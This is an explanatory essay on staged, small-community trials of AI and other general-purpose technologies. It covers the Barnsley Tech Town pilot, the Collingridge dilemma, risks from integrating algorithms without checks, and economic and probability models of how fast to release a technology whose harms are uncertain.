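# Testing general-purpose technologies in small communities before wide release, and the risk of integrating algorithms without checks

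## Testing a technology in a small community first: the proposal and the worry behind it

A general-purpose technology is one that people use across many sectors, that keeps improving, and that leads to further inventions. Steam power, electricity and computing are the standard examples, and many economists now add artificial intelligence (AI). Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, whose 1995 paper gave the idea its usual form, stressed that users of such a technology do much of the inventing. A better electric motor gives factory owners a reason to redesign their factories, which in turn makes it worthwhile to build even better motors.

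This is also why the harms are hard to foresee. The maker of a lawnmower can list most of the ways it will hurt someone, but the maker of an electric motor cannot, because most of the harm will come from machines that other people have yet to design.

One proposal is to try such technologies in a small community first, learn from what happens, and improve them before giving more people access. We call this a small-scale staged test, in which a limited group puts the technology to real use and each stage ends with a decision to widen its use, change it or withdraw it.

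### The proposal step by step

Suppose a company has built an AI assistant that drafts letters, reads invoices and answers staff questions, and wants to sell it to every office in the country. The proposal is to release it in one town first.

1. Someone chooses the town. It should resemble the places that will get the assistant later, and its people need some say, since they carry the risk for everyone else.
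2. The company releases the assistant to the town's firms and offices and to nobody outside. Staff do real work with it, for real customers.
3. Observers watch for some months. They collect the users' complaints, and they also look for externalities, meaning harms or benefits that fall on people other than the maker and the user. A job applicant whom a firm's assistant wrongly screens out has never touched the software and won't report a fault in it.
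4. The company makes an upgrade, a change to the technology between or during stages.
5. Whoever is in charge widens the release to more towns, runs another round, or withdraws the assistant.

Most of the difficulty is in the last two steps. An upgrade may change the risks as well as the product. Suppose the firms ask for an assistant that pays invoices instead of only reading them, and the company builds it. The assistant is now an AI agent, a system that takes actions through software tools, often over many steps, with little human input. Months of testing it on drafting letters are poor evidence of how safely it will move money. Repeating the stage after every upgrade of that size would slow the product a great deal, but skipping it would mean releasing something that the town never tried.

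Withdrawal only helps if the release is reversible, meaning that the harm stops when the maker withdraws the product. Reversing a release is easy in the first month. After a year, the firms may have let their bookkeepers go and thrown out the old filing system, so that switching the assistant off also does damage. Some harms, such as a leak of medical records, continue even after the assistant is switched off.

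### Gans's column and the Barnsley programme

In the newspaper column *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) called for small experiments with AI. He was responding to the March 2023 open letter in which more than 1,000 researchers and executives asked AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. He thought a pause would delay real benefits, such as those in cancer detection, and that fears about AI should rest on more than speculation. He accepted that many of AI's effects will be unforeseeable and hard to reverse. He compared AI to social media, where he saw no simple regulatory answer to the worry about children's mental health because the platforms are already everywhere. He therefore argued for experimenting while people can still limit the damage, studying effects as they appear, and reforming institutions and infrastructure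 so that adoption becomes easier to undo.

Gans's short column does not specify how large the experiments should be, how long they should last, or when to stop one. One of his historical examples also weakens his argument. Thomas Midgley invented both leaded petrol and the refrigerant Freon, and governments eventually banned both. Using Freon in one town's refrigerators would have had no measurable effect on the ozone layer. A small test will usually miss such scale-dependent harms, which are absent or weak when few people use a technology and appear when many do.

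Leaded petrol suits his argument better, because lead can poison the people of a single town. But a trial there would still depend on someone interpreting the results correctly. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, recall that the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s was so influential that his findings set an erroneous limit for safe exposure. If that authority had supervised a town trial, he might well have approved leaded petrol.

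Barnsley, in the north of England, is a partial counterpart to the one-town example. The British government named it the country's first "Tech Town" in February 2026. According to the UK government's *Barnsley becomes UK’s first government-backed Tech Town* (2026), officials will spend 18 months helping local firms adopt AI and testing AI tools, some for check-in and triage at the town's hospital and others in its schools and college. Residents can report their experience at public meetings. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the lessons would shape the national rollout. Government Technology's *Pilots begin in Barnsley tech town* describes an £800,000 fund for training small firms and residents. In August the UK government's *Barnsley residents to get practical AI training to help them find work* (2026) announced a further training scheme with paid placements, whose curriculum other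 colleges will be free to adopt.

Barnsley therefore has a community, real use and a channel for complaints, but it seems to lack a decision that depends on the results. The government did not name, in any of these announcements, a result that would make it withdraw a tool or hold back the national rollout. The minister's letter to Parliament, *Tech Town* (Narayan, 2026), describes the scheme both as a pilot and as an exemplar to showcase the benefits of safe AI adoption, and officials who need a showcase have little reason to look for harm. The town is also not really first. Its council already uses Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which is on sale to offices everywhere, so withdrawing it from Barnsley would not contain any harm it caused.

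### How it differs from other tests

The company could evaluate the assistant in a laboratory, using set questions and simulated tasks, before anyone relies on its answers. This endangers nobody, but it covers only the uses that the testers thought of. In December 2024 Microsoft gathered experts from eight fields to compare how each one tests for risk. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* reports that for genome editing and nanoscience, which, like AI, have many uses, risk thresholds were hard to set in the abstract, and the risks became easier to assess once someone had applied the technology to a particular purpose.

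A phased drug trial looks more like the town test, since doctors give the drug to a few people and then to more, with a decision at each phase. But the drug treats a specific disease and its formula stays fixed, while the assistant changes from month to month. One patient's pill also seldom affects another patient, whereas one firm's use of the assistant affects neighboring firms. Microsoft reports that strict testing before release, as in medicine and aviation, gives strong assurance but can be expensive and slow to adapt. In cybersecurity and banking, where the system under test interacts heavily with its surroundings, testers more often aim to learn about risks than to pass or fail a product.

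In a commercial beta test, a company gives an unfinished product to outside users, mainly to find bugs. Vlasta Stavova and colleagues, in Communications of the ACM (2018), recommend choosing testers who represent the eventual users as closely as possible. But even a representative group of users leaves out people who are affected by a product without using it, such as a job applicant rejected by an employer's software.

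A town test also differs from a regulatory sandbox and a staged rollout. A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement that lets a firm try a product on limited terms under a regulator's supervision. A town test could take place inside one, but a sandbox need not involve a community. In a staged rollout, a software maker sends a change to a small share of machines first, and to the rest only if no fault appears. This can catch a crash within hours, but it won't show how the assistant affects the town's schools.

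### The Collingridge dilemma

The case for testing early draws on *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology studies. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes his best-known statement of the problem: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. His example was the motor car. In 1908 people could easily have changed its design and the rules for its use, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that control is lost later because people and institutions arrange their lives around the technology, and groups with an interest in keeping it resist restrictions.

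A small-scale staged test is meant to reveal, before wide release, effects that people usually learn about only afterward. One town lives with the assistant while the rest of the country can still refuse it. It is less clear how much one town can reveal, because its firms will invent only some of the uses a whole country would, and they have months to do it instead of decades. For example, a town full of cars in 1908 would have shown the accidents and the dust, but probably not the growth of suburbs.

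Collingridge relied less on foresight than his reputation suggests. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite his dilemma and neglect his remedies. He wanted decisions that people can correct, where mistakes show up quickly and cost little to repair, alternatives stay available, and many small units do the work instead of a few large ones. He thought societies should avoid decisions they cannot take in small steps. His warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure, and he applied them to high-rise housing, nuclear power, irrigation schemes and the space shuttle.

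The AI assistant only partly meets these standards. A firm can subscribe or cancel in a day, but the assistant runs in large, costly, specialised data centres. If every office in town uses the same product, there is no alternative to fall back on. Collingridge would probably have wanted two or three rival assistants in the trial.

### Trial and error against precaution

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended learning by doing in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter written days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor. He attacked the demand that nobody try anything without a guarantee against error. First models are rarely reliable, he argued, and they become safe because people use them, find the faults and repair them. Fewer trials mean fewer mistakes to learn from, so more faults remain. He also argued that guarding against every conceivable harm costs so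 much that small organisations drop out. Risk is then concentrated in a few large ones, so an unforeseen failure does more damage.

Wildavsky called the two strategies anticipation (preventing harm beforehand) and resilience (recovering from it and learning). Anticipation requires a lot of knowledge. Wildavsky and Wildavsky write in *Risk and Safety* that regulators must know what the harm will be, how probable it is, and whether an effective remedy exists. They also object to the precautionary principle, the rule that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay protection against serious or irreversible damage. They say its supporters assume that the protective measures do no harm themselves.

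The precautionary reply is that some errors leave nobody able to learn from them. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, made this argument about disasters that would wipe out humanity or permanently and drastically cut short its potential. People cannot wait for such a disaster, limit the damage and draw lessons from it, so they must foresee the threat and pay to prevent it. The argument is sound for any risk of this kind, but it does not show which technologies carry one. Banning every technology that someone can imagine ending in catastrophe would stop a great many harmless ones.

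Wildavsky conceded part of this in *Searching for Safety*, where he agreed that society should sometimes act to prevent large-scale harm but held that resilience is usually better. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had already described the exception in *The Prophylactic Presidency*. They wrote that people who believe the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause catastrophe need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from.

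Current writing on AI is divided in the same way. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the resilience side in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. In a later essay for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they call restrictions on who may have AI brittle because such restrictions depend on a single chokepoint. The town test also depends on one, since the maker must be able to keep the assistant inside the town, and no maker can do that with a model that anyone may download. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) combines the two approaches, with rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in and separate scenario planning for extreme risks.

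A small-scale staged test mostly fits Wildavsky's position, but it adds a precaution by limiting the size of each error. That limit holds only if the error stays within the community. Economists have built formal models of how fast to release a technology under such a limit.

### The worry about integration

Integration means connecting algorithms so that one acts on another's output or updates without a person checking each step. The argument that this is risky has three steps.

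Algorithms first come to depend on one another. For example, a builder's software assistant reads a price list that a supplier's assistant wrote and places an order. The bank's software then approves the payment, and the accountant's assistant files the record. Several of these systems may also rely on a shared component, meaning a program, model or service that many otherwise separate systems depend on.

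People then stop checking the links, because the links nearly always work, checking takes time, and each firm can assume that the firm before it has checked.

After that, a fault can pass along the chain with nobody in a position to stop it. So can malicious code, which is software, or instructions to an AI agent, written to make a system act against its owner. A worm is malicious code that copies itself from one system to the next. An outbreak can grow only if the worm's reproduction number, the average number of further systems that one infected system infects, exceeds one. If ten assistants catch a worm with a reproduction number of 0.8, they infect about eight more, those infect about six, and the outbreak dies out after roughly 50 infections. At 1.5, the ten infect 15, those infect about 22, and the outbreak can keep growing until the worm runs short of new systems or someone stops it.

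Garrett (2013) set out this worry in *A World Run on Algorithms?*, written for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, nearly a decade before ChatGPT. He feared that a failure of the algorithms in energy systems would "ricochet" into water, heating and food supplies. His evidence came mostly from markets. Two algorithms on Amazon raised the price of a $100 book to $24 million before a person stepped in. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated selling helped to erase about $1 trillion of share value in minutes. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report a bomb at the White House. Trading software reacted to the words, and shares briefly lost $136 billion. That last case shows all three steps on a small scale, but it stayed within one sector and ended quickly, so the spread from energy to food was Garrett's projection.

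Experts canvassed later raised similar concerns. In Pew Research Center's *Code-Dependent* (2017), the management scholar Alf Rehn warned that spreading algorithms into more places gives attackers more ways in. Experts in a 2026 Elon University report saw less danger in a sudden disaster than in people slowly losing control and relying too heavily on AI for decisions, according to Elon News Network's *Elon University report urges institutions to lead response to AI's growing impact* (2026).

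Integration makes a town test hard to contain. The builder's supplier may be in another city, and the accountant's records go to a national tax office, so a fault in the town's assistant can spread beyond the town from the first day. The company could prevent this by giving the assistant a separate copy of every system it connects to, but it would then learn very little about what happens when the assistant is connected to the rest of the country.

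## Economic models of how fast to release a technology with unknown harms

Since 2023 economists have published several models of how fast society should release a technology that may turn out to be harmful. The models compare the benefits of early use with the possible harm to find the pace of release that leaves society best off. They contain no measurements of real harm, so a regulator cannot use them to judge whether a particular product is safe. They are useful mainly for showing how much a recommendation depends on the model's assumptions. In one model the best policy is decades of gradual adoption, in another it is often immediate release to everyone, and in a third it is a test on a small group.

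### Learning by waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may be harmless, or it may turn out at some unknown date to have damaging uses, such as disinformation or cyberattacks. If it does, sectors that have switched try to switch back, and some fail. Schools, for example, may be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it becomes clear that students learn less with them. A more capable technology does more harm when people misuse it.

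In this model, society learns about the risk only by waiting. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming, regardless of how many sectors have switched. A numerical example in an earlier version of the paper, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), starts with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming and an average wait of 20 years if it is. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

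A sector should switch once this year's gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck:

new − old > m × λ × η × [ old / (ρ − g) + (D − 1) × new / (ρ − G) ]

Here "new" and "old" are the sector's yearly output with each technology. The chance that a disaster is coming is m, the yearly chance that it arrives (if it is coming) is λ, and the chance that the sector cannot switch back is η. The square brackets contain the total loss to a stuck sector after the disaster arrives, which is the old technology's output plus damage of D per unit of new output, minus what the new technology still produces. Dividing by the discount rate ρ minus a growth rate (g for the old technology, G for the new) converts a growing yearly amount into its present value.

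As m falls and the new technology improves, the condition holds for more sectors, starting with those where D is lowest. The best path is therefore gradual, usually starting slowly and speeding up once society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming. The 2023 example assumes a 4% discount rate, an even chance of getting stuck, damage of between one and five times output, and an old technology that improves by 2% a year. Under these assumptions, the new technology should take about 40 years to reach every sector if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

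A better technology can take longer to spread because of the last term of the formula. At a 4% discount rate, a loss that starts at $1 a year and grows by 2.6% a year forever is worth about $71 today, but if it grows by 3.8% it is worth $500. Delay gives up relatively little, because most of the benefit of a fast-growing technology lies in the distant future. Only the more dangerous sectors have to wait longer, though. With the same numbers, the safest sectors would switch after about 9 years instead of 18, because the faster-growing technology soon becomes much better than the old one.

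The 60-year figure depends heavily on the assumption that damage in a stuck sector continues forever and grows almost as fast as people discount the future. If engineers could repair the sector within ten years, the expected loss would be far smaller and adoption could be much quicker. Acemoglu and Lensman note that faster adoption can be best if regulation prevents misuse.

Without regulation, firms would adopt the new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A social media company may even profit from disinformation that harms a democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a separate tax for each sector could correct this, but the regulator would have to know the damage in each sector. If the regulator cannot set such taxes, it can still do some good by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

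This work supports releasing a technology slowly, but it gives little support for testing it in one town first. In the model, the safest sectors adopt first because they have the least to lose, and nobody learns anything from watching them. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledged in the 2023 version that early adoption may help people learn in practice, and they left the study of experiments in a few sectors to future work.

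### Learning only through use

Gans called for small experiments with AI in a newspaper column, but in the formal model in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024), he assumes that nobody can discover a harm until people use the technology. His example is a social media algorithm whose short-term effects look harmless but which changes behaviour more broadly once it is in use.

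The model has two periods. In each, a unit of use brings a benefit b and, if the technology is harmful, also does damage d. In this example, b = 1, d = 4, and the probability m that the technology is harmful is 0.2. The discount factor δ is 0.9, so society values a gain in the second period at nine-tenths of the same gain in the first. Society chooses the share x of the economy that uses the technology in the first period. If the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this during that period is also x, so releasing it to a tenth of the economy gives a 10% chance of discovering the harm.

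Suppose the release is reversible. Releasing the technology to everybody brings an expected gain of 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.2 in the first period, and by the end of that period society knows whether the technology is harmful. There is an 80% chance that it is harmless and brings another 1 in the second period, which adds 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 to the expected gain. If it is harmful, society withdraws it and loses nothing more. The total is 0.92, compared with 0.18 if society holds the technology back until the second period.

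More generally, full release is worthwhile as long as b − md + δ(1 − m)b is not negative, which gives

m ≤ (1 + δ)b / (d + δb) = 1.9 / 4.9 = 0.39

When m exceeds 0.25, the technology does more harm than good on average in the first period. If m is between 0.25 and 0.39, society should still release it to everybody, despite this expected loss, to learn about its harms.

A small trial is never the best choice in this model. Each extra user adds the same expected loss and the same amount of information as the one before, so any release worth making is worth making to everyone. Suppose m is 0.3 and society tries the technology on a tenth of the economy. It loses 0.02 on average. If no harm appears, m falls only to about 0.28, which is still above 0.25, so society would stop there and the trial would have achieved nothing. Releasing the technology to everyone loses 0.2 in the first period but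 gains 0.63 from the second.

Now suppose that whoever adopts in the first period cannot stop, though everybody else can still refuse. The expected payoff becomes

(x + δ)(b − md) + δm(d − b) × x(1 − x)

The second part is the value of a warning. The technology is harmful with chance m, society finds out with chance x, and the remaining share of the economy, 1 − x, then avoids a net loss of d − b per unit of use. If nobody uses the technology the warning never comes, and if everybody uses it the warning comes too late to help. The payoff is highest at

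x = [b − md + δm(d − b)] / [2δm(d − b)] = 0.74 / 1.08 = 0.69

Society should therefore release the technology to 69% of the economy. This brings 0.43, against 0.38 for releasing it to everybody, so the precaution helps only a little. (Gans's 2024 manuscript misprints both the 0.39 and the 0.69 formulas, but the correct ones follow from the payoffs in its proofs.)

Reversibility matters much more when the technology is a little riskier. At m = 0.3, society should release a reversible technology to everyone and an irreversible one to no one. A company that wants to release quickly therefore has a strong reason to claim it can withdraw its product, and a regulator should check that claim. A product can also go from reversible to irreversible within a year, as the AI assistant does once firms have let their bookkeepers go.

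Gans's model gives surprisingly little support to his column. Releasing a technology to 69% of the economy is not a small experiment, and with this discount factor the best first-period share is always either zero or at least 41%. He suggests that, over more than two periods, it could be worth accepting limited adoption at first in order to learn, but he does not work out that case.

He also compares learning through use with what he calls lab learning, in which researchers can discover harms without adoption. He interprets Acemoglu and Lensman as assuming lab learning. If the release is reversible, lab learning gives no reason to speed up or delay adoption, whereas learning through use is a reason to adopt sooner. If the release is irreversible, both kinds of learning are reasons for caution when the technology looks beneficial on average. When it looks somewhat harmful on average, learning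 through use can still justify some early adoption.

According to the abstract of the published version (Gans, 2025), learning through use generally favours faster adoption, especially where people can reverse it. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary for general readers, overstates this by concluding that there is no reason to delay if people can learn about harms only in the real world. Gans himself finds a reason to delay when the release is irreversible.

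### When a small test can reveal a lot

Gans's result against small trials comes from the assumption that doubling the number of users doubles the chance of finding a harm. That may not hold if a product often makes the same mistake, because the first few hundred users may well find it and the next few hundred will mostly report it again.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer who can release an algorithm to all N households in a country or test it on fewer of them first. The chance that a test on n users produces information about the algorithm's harms is (n/k)^a, where k is the number of users needed to be certain of getting that information and the exponent a is less than one. If a = 0.5 and k = 10,000, a test on 100 users has a 10% chance of producing information, and doubling that chance takes 400 users.

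The best test size also depends on a benefit-cost ratio, R. The benefit is what each household can expect to gain later if society makes its decision with the test result in hand. The cost is the net harm that society expects from letting one more person use the algorithm now. The best size is

n = k × (a × R × N / k)^(1/(1 − a))

up to a maximum of k. Suppose N is 1,000,000 and R is 0.004. Then a × R × N / k is 0.2, its square is 0.04, and the best test has 400 users.

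If we measure everything in units of the expected net harm from one test user, a result is worth R × N = 4,000 units, because all one million households benefit from it.

| Test users | Chance of a result | Expected value of the result | Cost of the test | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 400 | 100 | 300 |
| 400 | 20% | 800 | 400 | 400 |
| 900 | 30% | 1,200 | 900 | 300 |
| 2,500 | 50% | 2,000 | 2,500 | −500 |
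| 10,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 10,000 | −6,000 |

Developers would choose a larger test because they ignore most of the harm to other people and are more optimistic about the result, which makes their own benefit-cost ratio higher. A developer whose ratio is 0.01 would test on 2,500 users, which does more harm than good when judged by the ratio for society as a whole.

Even the best test, with 400 users, has an 80% chance of revealing nothing. Society then withdraws the algorithm because the expected harm still exceeds the benefit, so few companies would be happy with such a trial.

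The argument for a small test also depends on k. Suppose only a release to the whole population is certain to produce information, so that k = N = 1,000,000. The formula then gives a test of 4 users, with a 0.2% chance of producing information. Society would in effect be rejecting the algorithm without a trial. Scale-dependent harms, such as Freon's effect on the ozone layer, are closer to this case than to the first case.

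### Why developers test too little, and why liability may not help

When the developer and society would both run a test, the developer's is too large, but the developer also skips tests that society would want. Suppose a subscription is worth £10 to its user, and the algorithm's side effects harm the developer only as much as they harm any one household. In a country of a million households, society wants a test once it expects one person's use to cost each household more than a thousandth of a penny, because a million such losses add up to £10. The developer wants a test only when the expected cost to each household exceeds £10. Even after a test, the developer will go ahead with some products that society would withdraw.

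The gap widens when a product harms its own users in ways they overlook, such as weakening their memory. These users pay full price, so the developer has less reason to look into the harm than if buyers foresaw it and paid less.

Economists' usual remedy is to make the developer pay for the harm it causes. In this model, that works if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk and the developer can pay for all the damage. Suppose a product would earn £10 million, and the regulator thinks it has a 10% chance of causing £500 million of damage. The expected damage is £50 million, so the regulator wants to stop the release. A developer who puts the chance at 1% expects to pay only £5 million, so it releases the product. A developer who agrees with the regulator but can pay at most £50 million also expects to pay £5 million, and releases it too.

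The regulator could instead tax the product in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm. This can stop a bad release, but it does not lead to a test of the right size, because an optimistic developer expects good news from a test and so wants too large a one. To correct this, the regulator would have to adjust the tax to each developer's beliefs, which it cannot observe. Asking developers does not help, because they would pay less tax by pretending to be pessimistic. A single tax rate suits only the average developer.

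Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage rule. If uncertainty is high, the regulator first permits a test on a limited number of users, 400 in their example. Once the results are public, it either approves full release or orders the developer to withdraw the algorithm. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as society and wants to test on at least 400 people, so each will sell exactly as many licences as the regulator allows. Guerreiro and colleagues cite existing regulatory sandboxes and Anthropic's restricted release of a model under Project Glasswing as practical examples of limited testing.

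This is close to the small-scale staged test and is the strongest theoretical argument for one among these models. But the regulator has the difficult task of estimating how much a test reveals and how much that information is worth. With an exponent of 0.5, doubling the estimate of the benefit-cost ratio quadruples the best test size. The model also uses the regulator's beliefs to evaluate every outcome. If the developer is right and the regulator is too pessimistic, the rule will reliably block good products.

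The recommended policy also changed between versions of the paper. In an earlier version with the same title, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that regulatory approval was not enough. They recommended mandatory testing together with liability for harm, and thought that developers would then not need approval before release. In that version, the developer also chose how novel to make its algorithm, and a more novel algorithm had more uncertain side effects. If developers faced only an approval decision, they would still design algorithms that were too risky, whereas liability gave them a reason to choose less novel ones.

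The 2026 model leaves out the choice of novelty and adds hidden disagreement about risk, which weakens the case for liability and strengthens the case for approval. Real developers choose how novel their products are and also disagree with regulators, so the 2026 model is weak grounds for concluding that liability is unnecessary. Neither version rules out requiring a test and approval while also holding the developer liable.

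### A hard cap against weak optimism

The models above assume that society knows how learning works, for example how quickly a disaster would arrive or how much a test of a given size reveals. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) drops that assumption. In its model, a laboratory develops a technology step by step and learns privately about its harms. The regulator does not know what the laboratory might learn, how fast, or whether it can learn anything, so the regulator looks for the rule that does best in the worst case. Koh and Sanguanmoo note that a step can also be a wider rollout, such as selling a new financial product to more customers, so the model applies to release as well as research.

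The best rule charges the laboratory a fixed fee to take part, does not tax each step, and sets a hard cap on how far it may go. Below the cap, the laboratory is free to act on what it learns. The laboratory always wants to go at least as far as the regulator does, so if it decides to stop, the regulator can be confident that stopping is right. Its decision to continue is much weaker evidence that continuing is right.

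The cap protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call growing but weak optimism. Suppose the next step would bring a gain of 1 if the technology is safe, but if it is unsafe, the laboratory would lose 10 and the public 100. The laboratory will go ahead if it thinks the odds that the technology is safe are better than 10 to 1, while the public would want odds of 100 to 1. After a year without incident, the laboratory's odds rise from 9 to 1 to 12 to 1, and it takes the step. The next step is more dangerous and requires better odds, but another year without incident raises the laboratory's confidence just enough. The laboratory sincerely believes each step is worth taking, but a regulator with the same beliefs would have stopped it every time because of the risk to the public.

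A tax on each step does not reliably prevent this, because some patterns of learning leave the laboratory just confident enough to pay the tax and carry on. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator's worst-case loss then has no limit. They think such learning is natural when the possible harms are rare and extreme, such as an engineered pandemic or a market crash, because every year without a disaster looks like evidence of safety.

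A cap holds back even a technology that the laboratory correctly knows to be safe, and Koh and Sanguanmoo agree that holding up progress forever would be "a different kind of tragedy". They show that if the regulator is learning too, it should move the cap as its own beliefs change, and only then. In the town trial, officials would ignore the company's assurances and open a second town when their own observers had become more confident. That requires observers who understand the technology, which may be the hardest part to arrange.

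### Countries that act alone

The most serious objection to a country adopting any of these rules alone is international competition. Lian and Schaab study this competition in an unpublished manuscript, *Regulating AI in the Grip of International Competition* (2026). Guerreiro and colleagues cite it as showing how strategic interactions between countries shape their incentives to regulate. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri describes how countries and companies can use regulation to protect their own interests.

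A country that restricts a technology gives up some of its benefits immediately. The country may still suffer the harm if it crosses borders and a rival releases the technology to everyone. A hard cap is much less effective if laboratories can move to a country without one.

Guerreiro and colleagues concluded in 2023 that national regulators can act alone when using an algorithm in one country does not hurt people in another, but need to cooperate when the harm is global or when countries compete by lowering taxes. A hiring tool that rejects good applicants mostly hurts people where employers use it, so one country can sensibly test it alone. AI-assisted cyberattacks can hurt people in other countries, so regulators would need to cooperate on them.

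Countries may also test too little because they share the results. Gans points out that each country can learn from adoption elsewhere, which usually leads to too little learning overall. The formula for the best test size shows how large the effect could be. Suppose ten countries of a million households each can use the results of a test, but the harm from the test users stays in the country that runs it. If that country counted only its own gain, it would test on 400 users. If it counted the gain to all ten, it would test on 10,000, enough to be certain of a result. The other nine therefore have good reason to share the burden or take turns running tests.

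Competition has some benefit for a cautious country, because the country can watch what happens to a rival that releases the technology first. But it will learn much less if the rival hides its failures.

### Where the models disagree

| Model | How people learn | What irreversible means | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | By waiting | Some sectors cannot switch back | Gradual adoption, safest sectors first |
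| Gans | Through use, in proportion to its scale | The first users cannot stop, but others can refuse | Release to everybody if it is reversible and the risk is modest; otherwise more caution |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | Through tests, where early users reveal most | There is no second decision to make | If uncertainty is high, a limited test, then approval or withdrawal |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Privately, as the technology advances | Nobody can undo progress | A hard cap that moves with the regulator's own evidence |

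The models conflict most directly over what a long period without disaster implies. Acemoglu and Lensman find that it justifies wider use, while Koh and Sanguanmoo find that it can tempt a laboratory to go too far. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society knows the average wait for a disaster if one is coming. In their example the average is 20 years, so 20 years without disaster reduce the risk from 20% to 8%. If the true average were 100 years, the same period would reduce the risk only to about 17%. A regulator who assumed an average of 20 years would then be far too confident.

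Guerreiro and colleagues and Gans also mean different things by an irreversible release. Guerreiro and colleagues represent it by giving the second period no weight, so there is no later decision for a test to inform. The regulator should then allow algorithms that are beneficial on average and forbid the rest. Their version fits an AI model that anyone can download, or malicious code that escapes from the test town, since the damage no longer stays with the people who took part. Gans's version fits an assistant that stays in the town after local firms have come to depend on it. The town can no longer give it up, but the rest of the country can still learn from the town's experience and refuse the assistant.

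Gans disagrees with Guerreiro and colleagues about small tests mainly because they make different assumptions about how information grows with the number of users. If k equals the whole population and the exponent is 1 instead of 0.5, the chance of learning equals the share of people who use the technology, which is what Gans assumes. The best first release is then either to everybody or to nobody. With a lower exponent and a k of 10,000, it can be best to start with a few hundred users. None of these economists estimates either number from data, and both will vary with the harm. For example, a few hundred users would probably notice an assistant that misreads invoices, but not a scale-dependent harm.

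## What a small trial can and cannot detect: probability and network models

Elementary probability shows how much a trial of a given size can reveal about harms that affect users independently of each other. When harms spread from system to system, what a trial can reveal depends on how the systems connect, and a small trial may reveal nothing about them.

### Rare harms and the rule of three

Suppose the AI assistant seriously harms one user in 10,000, for example by leaking a medical record. If p is the chance of harm per user, the chance that all n users in a trial escape is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one case is therefore

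1 − (1 − p)^n

If a harm affects 1 in 10,000 users, a trial of 1,000 users has a 9.5% chance of producing at least one case. The chance is 63% with 10,000 users and 95% with 30,000.

Doubling a trial from 1,000 users to 2,000 nearly doubles the chance of a case, to 18%, much as Gans assumes. Doubling it from 30,000 to 60,000 raises the chance only from 95% to 99.8%, which is closer to the diminishing returns in the model by Guerreiro and colleagues.

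Now suppose the trial ends without a case. To find out how high the harm rate could still be, we can look for the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three: if none of n users is harmed, the harm rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. A trial of 1,000 users in which nobody is harmed therefore cannot rule out a harm rate of 3 in 1,000, which would mean 300,000 people harmed in a release to 100 million.

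Drug regulators rely on the rule of three for side effects that nobody saw in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of an inhaled painkiller in 1,250 patients. If none of them had developed liver trouble, the researchers could have put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected some patients to develop liver trouble even without the drug, so they also needed a comparison group. The town trial has the same problem with misfortunes that would happen anyway. For example, a firm that loses a customer will seldom know whether the assistant was the cause.

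The rule also assumes that somebody would notice a case. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a study that reports no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, in how many patients, and for how long. Poor records can also mislead assessors. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that decides whether to override a self-driving car. Their illustrative log contains 50,000 decisions, with two needless interventions and two missed dangers. If the log recorded only "four failures", an assessor would have to guess how many were missed dangers. They show that assessors who try to guess cautiously can still be dangerously optimistic.

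### Staged release against immediate release

If the company releases the assistant to 100 million people at once, the assistant will harm about 10,000 of them. The company could instead release it in four stages, with new users each time, and withdraw it after any stage in which observers find a case of harm.

| New users | Chance of reaching this stage | People harmed if it does | Average contribution |
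|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 90% | 1 | 0.9 |
| 100,000 | 33% | 10 | 3.3 |
| 100 million | 0.0015% | 10,000 | 0.15 |

The staged release harms between four and five people on average. Most of the protection comes from the third stage, since the first will probably detect nothing.

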